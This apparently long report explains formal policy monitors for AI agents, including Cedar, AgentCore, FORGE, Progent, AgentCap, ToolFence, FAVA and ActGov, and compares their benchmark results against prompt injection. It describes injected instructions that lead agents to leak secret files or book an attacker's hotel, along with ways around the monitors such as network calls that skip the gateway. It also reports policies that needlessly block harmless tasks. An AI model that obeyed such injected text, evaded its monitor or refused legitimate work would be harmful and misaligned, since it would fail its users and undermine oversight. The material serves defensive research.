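Cedar's developers wanted fast production code as well as proofs, and proving a large program correct is difficult. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues explain in *How We Built Cedar* (2024) how they divided the work. They wrote a small, readable version of Cedar in Lean and proved theorems about it, for example:

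- Cedar allows a request only if some permit applies.
- If any forbid applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it on suitable data can't cause certain kinds of error, such as comparing a number with a piece of text.

The production version is a separate program written in Rust. To check that it matches the Lean version, the developers use differential testing. A program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs both versions on them, and reports any disagreement. For parts that have no Lean version, such as the code that reads policy text, the developers test general properties, such as that printing a policy and reading it back should give the same policy.

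The developers found four bugs in Cedar's validator while working on the proofs. Random testing found 21 more in various parts of Cedar that code reviews and ordinary tests had missed. The theorems hold for the Lean model, but only very probably for the program that customers run, because testing can't show that no bugs remain. Still, this is fairly close to what Anderson asked for in 1972, a proof about the design together with evidence that the running system corresponds to it.

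The Lean bugs of July 2026 matter less for Cedar's proofs than they would for proofs written by an untrusted agent. Exploiting the bugs took deliberate effort, and Cedar's developers have no reason to get an invalid proof past their own checker.

### Checking agents' tool calls

Amazon's AgentCore is a set of services for running AI agents. Its Policy feature, which Amazon previewed in December 2025 and released for general use in 2026, applies Cedar to tool calls. Agents reach their tools through a gateway. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway pauses the call and turns it into a Cedar request:

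1. The principal comes from the access token that accompanied the call, usually an OAuth token.
2. The action is the tool the agent wants to use.
3. The resource is the gateway.
4. The context contains the arguments, such as an amount of money or an email address.

If the policies allow the request, the gateway passes the call to the tool. A company can therefore let a customer-service agent issue refunds only below a fixed amount, and that limit holds whatever a customer writes in the conversation. The company can also run the policies in a mode that only records decisions, to see which legitimate calls they would block. People who don't know Cedar can describe a rule in ordinary English and have the service draft it in Cedar.

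The gateway is a reference monitor, but whether it checks every action depends on the developer. If the agent can also run commands on a machine with internet access, it could send mail without using the gateway's mail tool, and no Cedar policy would apply.

Cedar can directly enforce Dana's limit on the recipient. It evaluates each request separately, so another component has to count the messages. The rule about public content protects Dana only if the label marking content as public comes from a part of the system that the assistant can't control.

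To write different rules for Dana and the assistant, the organization also needs tokens that identify the agent as well as the user.

Cedar's proofs, tests and benchmarks are good evidence that the gateway will apply its rules correctly and quickly, but they don't show how often those rules will stop a harmful call or block a useful one. That depends on the policies customers write and what their agents try to do.

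### What survived

The original programme's most successful idea was to give policies an exact mathematical meaning, in a language restricted enough for a computer to analyse. Denying requests by default also survived, as did the small monitor that doesn't rely on the requester's honesty. Machine-checked proof survived too, but is now used differently. In PCA the requester proves that one request is permitted, whereas at Amazon the developers prove in advance that Cedar decides every request as its definition requires, and a solver proves facts about whole policies.

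Neither requester-written proofs nor "says" has reached general use. Cedar cannot express that the registrar made one claim and the assistant another, because the application collects all the facts and Cedar treats them as true. That works well when a single organization runs the application and trusts its own data. When agents from several companies pass work to each other, someone has to decide whose claims to accept before Cedar receives them, and the proofs don't cover that decision.

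Agents may also weaken some of the old objections to PCA. Software can do the tedious work of searching for proofs and keeping track of certificates, and a half-second delay matters less when the language model takes several seconds to respond. But people would still have to decide what to delegate, and companies would still have to agree to accept each other's credentials.

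## How well do logical policies restrain language-model agents in tests?

Researchers give language models practice tasks with and without a monitor, then compare the results to measure how often a policy stops harmful calls and how often it blocks useful ones.

The monitors in these experiments all run outside the model, treat it as untrusted, and check each of its tool calls. If a monitor blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation, so the agent can look for a permitted way to finish the job.

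Most of the experiments use AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, in which an attacker has planted instructions in something the agent reads. The main measures are the share of tasks the agent completes and the share of attacks that achieve their goal.

### Rules about a single call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that checks the tool name and arguments of each call against a set of rules. As in Cedar, a prohibition overrides any permission, and the monitor blocks a call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

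Suppose Dana asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list that Lee emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing Dana's recent mail and sending Dana the summary on a chat service, so the assistant now needs permission to read mail and post messages. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another permission.

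The useful change and the harmful one both come from text the assistant has read. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver to sort changes by their effect. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so the set of allowed calls can't grow without it, even if the injected text manipulates the model that writes the rules. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It doesn't guarantee that the first policy was narrow enough, or that whoever approves the changes makes good decisions.

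With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task success. But the approver in this test accepted every proposed change, to imitate a careless user, so the theorem placed no limit on the policy. The 1.0% mostly measures how well GPT-4o writes rules. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed, attack success was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so this review may not take much effort.

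On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

### When harm depends on where the data came from

Progent and AgentCore's gateway both check a call and its arguments, but these don't show whether the text of Dana's message came from the report's public or confidential pages.

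In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, a monitor that records the history and lets rules refer to it. They called the first version PCAS. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which presents a different monitor, reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. The tests of FORGE count violations and completed tasks separately.

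FORGE keeps an event graph of messages, tool calls and tool results, with an arrow from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it, and a model's reply depends on every message the model received. If two agents work at the same time without exchanging anything, no arrow connects their work, so a malicious document that one reads doesn't count against the other.

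The policy is a Datalog program. Five rules are enough to stop an agent from sending secrets out after it has read untrusted text:

```
tainted(e)    :- untrusted_input(e)
tainted(e)    :- depends_on(e, d), tainted(d)
has_secret(e) :- sensitive_input(e)
has_secret(e) :- depends_on(e, d), has_secret(d)
deny(a)       :- external_send(a), tainted(a), has_secret(a)
```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, so they follow a chain of influence of any length. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to summarize a document from a supplier, and the document contains an injected instruction to send out internal data:

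| Event | Untrusted influence | Secret influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2. The assistant opens the supplier's document | No | No |
| 3. The store returns the document | Yes, labelled as untrusted | No |
| 4. The assistant opens an internal file | Yes, from 3 | No |
| 5. The store returns the internal file | Yes, from 4 | Yes, labelled as sensitive |
| 6. The assistant tries to mail an outside address | Yes, from 5 | Yes, from 5 |

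Event 6 meets all three conditions of the last rule, so FORGE blocks it.

The graph records what may have influenced a message, not what the message contains. Once the assistant has read the confidential pages, everything it writes counts as secret, even an accurate summary of the public pages. One untrusted email in its context would then be enough for these rules to block Dana's message to Lee. But if the assistant has read nothing untrusted and includes confidential text by mistake, the message goes through, because the last rule blocks a message only when both kinds of influence are present.

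### How FORGE decides, and what it guarantees

When an agent attempts an action, FORGE works through these steps:

1. It pauses the action and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the event graph contains everything the action depends on.
3. It gathers facts about the action and the graph, and checks credentials to establish which user or agent is responsible.
4. It runs the Datalog program on those facts.
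5. If the program derives "deny", FORGE blocks the action and returns an explanation. If it derives only "allow", the action proceeds. If it derives neither, a default that the operator has chosen applies.

Agents and tools run at the same time, so without step 2, FORGE might approve an email before the graph showed that the assistant had just read a secret file.

The guarantee is that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that two conditions hold:

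- **Complete mediation.** FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers before it has any effect.
- **Faithful observation.** The facts that FORGE gives the program correctly describe the events, their dependencies, the actions and the identities.

Given these conditions, the guarantee follows from step 5 and holds for any model and any injected text. Whether the conditions are met depends on the installation. FORGE attaches to the functions that agent frameworks use to call tools and to two common libraries for web requests, so code that opens a network connection another way bypasses it. The graph can also miss messages if a function that FORGE observes starts several tasks at once.

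Some facts that a policy depends on are uncertain. In a demonstration with the personal assistant OpenClaw, a manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week. The policy forbids an answer that reveals why Alex is busy, and a language model judges whether a draft reveals the reason. FORGE blocked a draft that mentioned a doctor's appointment, and OpenClaw rewrote it to give only the times. But if the language model misses a cleverly worded reason, the monitor will apply its rule correctly to a false fact and let the answer through.

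A demonstration with a programming agent avoids such judgements. The agent may publish its code only if the code has passed security scans since the last edit. When the agent wrote a search page that would have let attackers run their own database commands, FORGE blocked publication until the agent had run the scanner, fixed the fault and scanned again. The policy still relies on the scanner to find the fault.

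### FORGE with secret files, drug data and customers

In the first measured test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent could read files at four levels of secrecy and send email. The test injected instructions, disguised as a mandatory audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. When its only safeguard was a written instruction not to leak data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three settings, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time.

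In the five attacks, the agent tried to send six emails that the rules about untrusted and secret data forbade, and FORGE blocked them all. The agent itself followed the rules no better with FORGE than without it.

The drug-safety test used five GPT-4.1 agents that answer questions such as whether the drug amphotericin B raises the risk of kidney failure. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval before requesting drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and approval from an earlier session didn't count. Without the FORGE monitor, the agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, they attempted 40 and it blocked them all, so they obtained approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct both with and without FORGE.

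This shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps across several agents. It is a weak test of the approval itself, because FORGE's message to blocked agents was to keep asking until they got it.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a much larger test on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and an online shop. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 164 tasks, running each task four times per model. All the agents had the company's rules in their instructions, and in half of the runs FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of those rules.

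| | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, average success | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Airline, success in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Shop, average success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Shop, success in all four trials | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The benchmark checks the company's records at the end of each task, so a forbidden cancellation usually counts as a failure. Blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover. Of the 68 airline trials in which FORGE blocked something, 52 still succeeded, as did 108 of the 131 such shop trials. The effect on airline tasks varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini slipped from 82.5% to 81.0%.

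Agents can complete a task while breaking the rules. In 17 of the shop trials without FORGE, agents looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these trials still got full marks. Both companies also forbade agents from making more than one tool call at a time, but neither the benchmark nor the Datalog policy checked this. Agents broke that rule in about a third of the airline turns that used tools, with or without FORGE.

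### The price of security on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, using FORGE to enforce each on a GPT-4o agent. The stricter one comes from Fides, a system introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It forbids the agent from taking any action with significant effects after reading untrusted content, and from disclosing confidential content to any recipient who lacks clearance.

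The other policy uses provenance rules, which trace where each argument of a call came from. They ask three things:

- **Is the destination trusted?** An address must appear in the user's request or another trusted source.
- **Did the user ask for this kind of effect?** A request to read files doesn't authorize deleting them.
- **Is this the right target?** If the user asks to delete the largest file, FORGE works out from the file listing which one that is and compares it with the agent's choice.

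The last check needed an extra rule. After the agent deletes the largest file, a new listing shows the next one as the largest, so a simple version of the check would let the agent keep deleting files. FORGE therefore blocks a deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different file as the largest.

The provenance rules would let the assistant mail Lee even after reading a stranger's email, because Dana's request contains Lee's address. They wouldn't let it mail Bob at an address from the stranger's email. These rules check where the message goes but not whether its text is public, so the assistant still needs the earlier rules about secrets.

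Each configuration ran through all the tasks and attacks five times. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results. This reminder alone makes attacks succeed less often.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Reminder and tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
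| Reminder and FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Reminder and FORGE, stricter policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The provenance rules stop nearly as many attacks as the stricter policy and let the agent finish almost twice as many ordinary tasks. But the agent still completes about 20 fewer of the 97 tasks than with the reminder alone. FORGE tested the stricter policy on an ordinary agent. The policy might do better inside Fides itself, which can hide untrusted content from the agent until the agent needs it.

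The tool filter, in which a language model chooses from the user's request which tools the agent may use, is a strong alternative. Replacing it with the provenance rules lowers attack success by another 2.2 percentage points and ordinary task success by almost 11. However, a filter can't stop an attack that uses a permitted tool with a different recipient.

Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how common and harmful attacks are. If one run in a thousand contains an attack, then over 100,000 runs, adding the provenance rules to the reminder would stop about 13 attacks that would otherwise succeed and leave about 21,000 more tasks unfinished. An organization might accept that for bank transfers but probably not for restaurant bookings. It could also have a person decide the blocked cases.

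Explanations helped less here than in customer service. With the provenance rules, agents finished only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which FORGE blocked an action. An airline agent told that it can't add an unwanted bag can leave the bag out, but an explanation doesn't help if the policy forbids every way of doing the task.

Palumbo and colleagues also examined the attacks that still succeeded. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successes when the agent merely attempts the forbidden calls. Excluding those, the attack success rate under the provenance rules is 0.2%, or 10 of 4,745 attacked runs. In all ten, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which never reaches the monitor because it involves no tool call.

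Without the reminder, the agent also made three harmful bookings. The injected text asked for the most expensive hotel in Paris on the user's dates. The hotel was in the trusted catalogue, and the policy had no rule about the user's price limit, so it allowed the bookings. They did not violate FORGE's guarantee, which covers only actions that the policy denies.

### What the checks cost

With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median check took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the monitor. Whole tasks slowed down more, largely because an agent has to call the language model again after FORGE refuses an action.

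| Test | Average time without FORGE | With FORGE | Average cost without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret files, untrusted-and-secret rule | 5.3 s | 11.1 s | 0.3 cents | Under 0.5 cents |
| Drug safety | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 5.9 cents | 7.1 cents |
| Airline | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 25.7 cents | 26.6 cents |
| Shop | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | 25.6 cents | 26.1 cents |
| AgentDojo, provenance rules | 5.9 s | 7.7 s | Not recorded | Not recorded |

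### AgentCap: a token for each declared purpose

FORGE needs a policy in advance and checks actions against the whole event graph. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) instead issues a short-lived signed token for each approved call. The agent names a purpose, such as "pay a bill", from a fixed list, and the token covers one action on one resource for that purpose in one session. A token for sending money might last 30 seconds and work once.

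A hijacked agent can declare a false purpose, so the declaration alone offers little protection. AgentCap also checks where sensitive arguments came from. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, the agent gets no token, even if its declared purpose is to pay a bill. The policy can also require earlier steps, such as checking the balance before a payment, and forbid dangerous combinations of permissions.

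Repeated refusals reduce an agent's authority. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every refusal or other anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. By default, an agent can no longer change anything after two anomalies and loses all its permissions after three. This limits how long a hijacked agent can probe for gaps, but an attacker might also shut down a useful agent by provoking three refusals.

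The tests compared AgentCap with the same agents unprotected, on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks succeeding, unprotected | With AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
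| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

With the same policies, some attacks succeeded against GPT-4o but none against GPT-5.4, so the zero success rates depend partly on the model. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao trace GPT-4o's remaining failures to harmful final answers, sensitive arguments that the policy didn't protect, and untrusted sources that it didn't label. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

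In a rerun with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, against 78.4% for AgentCap, because its generated rules often blocked legitimate values that the rule writer hadn't anticipated. The comparison favours AgentCap in one respect, because its developers wrote a policy for each area after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, whereas Progent has to write rules for each request as it arrives. However, AgentCap's developers fixed their policies before the tests began and included no rules about particular attacks.

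### ToolFence: contracts with a limited number of uses

Like Progent, *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) generates the policy from the user's request, but it does so before the agent reads anything from outside. A separate language model turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted tools, the source of each sensitive argument and the number of uses.

ToolFence represents the contract as a Petri net, a model in which tokens move between places. A step can happen only when the tokens it needs are present. In ToolFence, a call goes ahead only if

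stage is right ∧ tool and effect match ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0

When a user asks to pay 100 dollars to BillPay, the request creates one token for that payment. If injected text then prompts a call to pay Mallory the same amount, ToolFence blocks it because the recipient differs, even though the tool and amount match. Tool results go into a separate data store, where they can supply values for later steps but can't create permissions.

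This design also suits Dana's one-message limit, because ToolFence reserves the single use before the message goes out and, after a timeout, keeps it reserved until someone finds out what happened.

The contract may omit a step that the task turns out to need. A language model acting as a judge then reviews the missing permission and may add it. Matching calls against permissions is deterministic, but the permissions depend on two language models.

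In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, ToolFence reduced attack success from 45.4% to 5.1%. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success to 24.0%. Removing only the judge hardly changed attack success, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence. So in this test the fixed checks provided most of the security, and the judge helped the agent complete its tasks.

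Li and colleagues tested ToolFence against attacks that reach the agent in different ways. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | How the attack reaches the agent | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text the agent reads during the task | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Tool results and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Descriptions of the tools | 38.1% | 6.1% |
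| AgentLAB | A chain of planted records | 76.3% | 29.4% |

ToolFence lowered the success rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks only slightly, from 66.3% to 64.3%. In a sample of 200 cases, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without a defence.

AgentLAB's attacks are harder to stop because they spread a false story over several emails, calendar entries and files. The harmful step then looks like a necessary part of the task, so the judge may approve it. With ToolFence, the attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 38.3% of the time against Llama.

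### How much a zero proves

Under each FORGE setting, all five attacks on the secret files failed. Five trials alone can't rule out a high success rate, because an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row with probability 0.55⁵, or about 5%. FORGE's guarantee is a better reason for confidence if its two conditions hold, and the trials are a small check that they did.

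A larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but only for attacks like those in the sample. ToolFence stopped every AgentDojo attack but missed 29.4% of AgentLAB attacks with the same agent model. Results from different teams aren't directly comparable. AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o without a monitor or a reminder succeeded 25.2% of the time in FORGE's tests, 39.9% in Progent's and 45.6% in AgentCap's.

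The attackers in these benchmarks are also limited. AgentDojo inserts prepared messages, some of which use the agent's tool names. AgentLAB's attacks are more sophisticated because a team of AI agents refined them over many attempts, but the team did this against a different model and then left the attacks unchanged. In the main experiments, nobody studied the monitor and designed new attacks to get around it. Shi and colleagues did try one adaptive attack, aimed at users who approve too much, and report that Progent still substantially reduced its success.

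A real attacker could keep trying, and the explanations that help an honest agent recover could also reveal to the attacker which condition a blocked call failed to meet. FORGE's guarantee would still cover every call the policy denies, so the attacker would do better to look for harmful calls that the policy allows, like the hotel booking in Paris.

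## How does anyone know that a formal policy says what was meant?

The agent that booked the attacker's hotel in Paris broke no rule, because the policy left out the user's price limit. If a policy is wrong, a valid proof gives a permission that nobody intended. Palumbo and colleagues, whose monitor FORGE enforced that policy, therefore treat writing a correct policy and enforcing it as separate jobs.

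### Three versions of Dana's instruction

Suppose somebody turns "send the public summary to Lee, once" into a rule for the mail tool. Each of these versions looks reasonable:

| Version | The monitor allows a message if | What else gets through |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lee is among the recipients, the text carries a public label, and the assistant has sent nothing yet | A message to Lee with a copy to Bob |
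| B | Lee is the only recipient, the summarizing tool has returned a public summary, and the assistant has sent nothing yet | Confidential text, since nothing requires the message to contain that summary |
| C | Lee is the only recipient, the text is exactly the public summary that the tool returned, and no earlier send has completed | Two copies, if the assistant makes the second call before the first finishes |

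All three allow the message Dana wants, refuse a message addressed only to Bob, and refuse a second message after the first has arrived. None contains a contradiction or allows everything.

The fault in version C could easily occur in practice. Amazon's Dogwood language extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). One example in AWS's guide, *Authoring temporal policies*, limits an approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. Two transfers requested at the same moment could both pass that check. Counting requests instead of completed calls would prevent this, but the counts cover only one session, and the guide warns that a caller can reset them by starting a new one.

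### Writing, translating and generating policies

People can write policies by hand, as AgentCap's developers did for each area of AgentDojo. But many organizations already have their rules in ordinary language, and a language model can translate them much faster than a person can. For *ActPlane* (2026), a monitor that works at the operating-system level, an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies in 34 minutes. Each cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated 11 dollars for a rule written by a software engineer. Every translation compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. However, compiling only shows that a rule is well formed, and all of Dana's versions could compile.

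A system can also derive a new policy from each task, as Progent and ToolFence do. Such a policy can be very narrow, naming Lee and expiring when the job is done. But the agent may start work before anyone has looked at the policy.

Palumbo and colleagues define two checks on a translation:

- **Coverage:** every relevant requirement in the original has at least one rule in the policy.
- **Faithfulness:** every rule has a source in the original that justifies it.

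A forgotten price limit is a failure of coverage, and a condition that the model made up is a failure of faithfulness. If each rule carries the number of the requirement it came from, a program can confirm that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement. It can't prove that a rule means the same as its requirement, because an English sentence has no formal definition to compare the rule with. Version B would pass the program's check, since its conditions for "to Lee", "the public summary" and "once" all come from Dana's sentence, but it still lets confidential text out.

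A person or another language model has to judge whether the formal policy says what was meant. A separate Amazon product extracts logical rules from documents and, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, scores coverage and accuracy from 0 to 1. A score seems right for this kind of judgment because it doesn't look like a proof.

### How often translations go wrong

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured errors in translating written requirements into formal policies in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They took 714 sentences from the requirements for health-record, course-registration and conference software. A language model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and an ordinary program turned the templates into a policy. The researchers then graded each result against its sentence, with a language model's help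 and without seeing which of several competing systems had produced it.

They counted 95.7% of the translations as faithful, while the other systems reached at most 90.3%. But the faithful translations include some with minor problems, such as a name that is too general, which can grant unintended access. Only 77.0% had no problem at all. Even with a 4.3% error rate, a policy of 20 sentences would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.957^20, or about 58%, if errors were independent.

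Enforcement was far more reliable than translation. Habib and colleagues loaded the policies into the Policy Machine, NIST's enforcement software, and it gave the expected decision on all 390 test requests. But it can't check conditions such as "before registration closes", so a simple export would have made 98 of the 715 permissions apply at all times, however well the model had translated them. The researchers recommend leaving those permissions out and having the application check them.

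Checks on a policy's form miss most errors of meaning. In one test, researchers deliberately widened 120 rules, for example by giving access to a patient's whole record where the sentence allowed only the medical identifier. Structural checks caught 11. Habib and colleagues caught 109 with back-translation, in which a program writes each rule out in English and a language model judges whether the original sentence states it. On the real translations, back-translation and a few fixed checks sent 75 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that had been translated wrongly. Three of the five wrong translations they missed had left out a condition.

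Palumbo and colleagues also compared translated policies with decisions recorded in test runs, where a language model played the customer. They translated the airline's rules from the customer-service benchmark five times. Each time, they revised the policy until they had either resolved every disagreement with a language model judge about the recorded decisions or attributed it to a mistake by the judge. On new tasks, agents completed every trial under two of the five policies but only two thirds of trials under the worst.

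Most of the failures came from cancellations. The airline's rules require an approved reason only when a customer relies on travel insurance, but the faulty translations required one from everyone. The recorded conversations included only three attempted cancellations, and according to the judge, all three should have been refused, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the record. Here the mistake blocked legitimate requests, but a rule that allows too much could go undetected in the same way if the records contain no example of the abuse.

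### Where FAVA's guarantee begins

In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive permissions from each task and state which part of the process they can guarantee. A language model reads the task and fills in a structured permission request that lists the user's intent, the data that needs protection, the actions involved, any steps that must come first, and the places data may go. Each entry points to the words that support it.

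An ordinary program converts the request into a graph of data sources, tool calls and destinations. Labels such as "secret" spread along the graph as data moves from one step to the next. Before any action with outside effects, an SMT solver checks rules such as

for every step v: ¬(secret(v) ∧ network_send(v))

Once the evidence is in the graph, FAVA is formally guaranteed to block any flow that its rules forbid, provided that every action passes through its gateway. But if the model never labels the confidential pages of Dana's report as secret, even a correct solver will find no violation in mailing them. FAVA removes a secret label only after a trusted tool has processed the text, so a model can't make the text count as safe just by calling it a "summary".

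FAVA also blocks an action if the solver finds no violation but the model has marked the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. This caution shows in the results:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench, instructions for programming agents | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety, general agent tasks | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
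| ActPlane, recorded traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

FAVA decided 90.5% of the 801 cases correctly, but on the first two sets, where the model had to interpret ordinary language, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless tasks. A program that blocked everything would have scored 87.5% on those sets, slightly more than FAVA's 86.8%. On the recorded traces, the benchmark supplied evidence that marked the violations, so the perfect score shows that the solver works when given the right facts.

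Zhang and colleagues blame the extraction step for the errors. In one case, FAVA blocked an apology because the apology quoted a user's offensive words. In another, the model missed a software project's testing rules, so the solver had nothing to enforce.

### ActGov: a solver checks the rules a model proposes

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver earlier, while the policy is still a draft. A language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools, examples of ordinary tasks, and records of earlier failures. The rules refer to a fixed list of facts about each tool call, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source or whether a user's approval is still pending. Each fact has only a few possible values.

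People also state security properties, called invariants, that every policy must preserve. One example is that untrusted text must never cause data to leave over the network. For each invariant I, the solver looks for a combination of facts r and a decision v that satisfy

possible(r) ∧ policy(r, v) ∧ ¬I(r, v)

Any solution is a counterexample, a case where the draft policy would break the invariant. The model then revises the rules, and the solver checks them again. ActGov accepts the policy only when no counterexample exists for any invariant. It then freezes the policy and applies it to each tool call without running the solver again.

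On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack on agents built on four different models, and the share of ordinary tasks they completed fell by between 4 and 14 percentage points. AgentDyn is harder, because its legitimate tasks also require agents to follow some instructions from outside sources. These are the AgentDyn results for an agent built on DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Policy | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
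|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Developed on AgentDyn, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDyn, automatically | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Developed on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |

The automatic version also had fewer rounds of revision and half the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of human review. When two other models wrote the rules automatically, the agent completed only about 30% of its tasks.

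ActGov checks every policy with the solver before using it, but policies that pass can still produce very different results. A policy that refuses nearly everything easily preserves the invariants. The solver also checks only the properties someone has stated, so if no invariant covers copied recipients, a rule like version A could pass. At run time, a language model still supplies some of the facts, such as the source of an argument, and if those facts are wrong, a sound policy can give the wrong decision.

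### Drafting Cedar from ordinary English

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how AgentCore checks a Cedar policy that a model has drafted from an administrator's English. AgentCore first confirms that the draft refers to real tools and arguments. It then turns the policy into a formula and detects rules that allow everything, deny everything, or contain impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member because the model wrote "and" instead of "or". It sends errors back to the model for correction. When someone attaches the policies to a gateway, AgentCore also checks them together for conflicts and redundancy.

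AWS reports that this loop significantly improves the drafts but gives no error rate. The checks catch mistakes that make a rule pointless or absurd, but Dana's three versions are neither, so they would pass.

The newer service for Dogwood handles this more openly. According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service splits a document into single rules, sets aside any it can't express, and translates the rest. For instance, it would set aside "always act in the customer's best financial interest" because that rule places no condition on a particular action. Without this filter, the model might turn such a rule into a valid policy that enforces something else.

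Some of the ambiguity is in the original rules. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account. A limit on the total "transferred" could count attempts or only successful transfers, and in Amazon's example the translator chose attempts. AWS returns each policy beside the sentence it came from and asks the document's owner to compare them, because validation can't confirm that the policy matches what its author meant.

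### How well can people judge the result?

People don't always agree on what a written rule means. Two annotators independently classified the sentences that Habib and colleagues used, and their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They only had to choose the type of rule, such as a permission or a prohibition, which is much easier than writing the whole rule. The reference answers also described a resource too broadly for 18 of the 714 sentences. For example, one sentence let patients see their upcoming appointments, but the reference rule covered past appointments too.

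The Grey study of office doors was more encouraging. Owners' electronic policies matched their wishes better than their physical keys did, but those policies covered a few rooms and people the owners already knew.

Amazon recommends Cedar partly because, it says, auditors without a technical background can read it, but one of AWS's own examples shows that reading a rule is easier than foreseeing its effects. A policy permits bulk discounts unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception to "includes a limited-edition product and exceeds 200 units". The extra condition looks stricter, but it narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. An automatic comparison of the two policies immediately shows that the new one is more permissive.

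### What a short, explicit policy offers

Supporters of formal policies can reply that a wrong written rule is still better than a wrong judgement inside a language model, because people can read the rule, test it and argue about it. The errors above support this reply, since researchers traced the hotel booking to a missing price condition and the blocked cancellations to a misplaced requirement. Once somebody corrects such a rule, the corrected version applies to every later request.

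Testing can also go well beyond a few examples. Someone could ask a solver whether version A allows any message that reaches a person other than Lee, and it would return the message copied to Bob. Dana may find that message easier to judge than the formula behind it. But someone has to think of the question first, and a person who never considered copied recipients would probably leave them out of both the rule and the tests.

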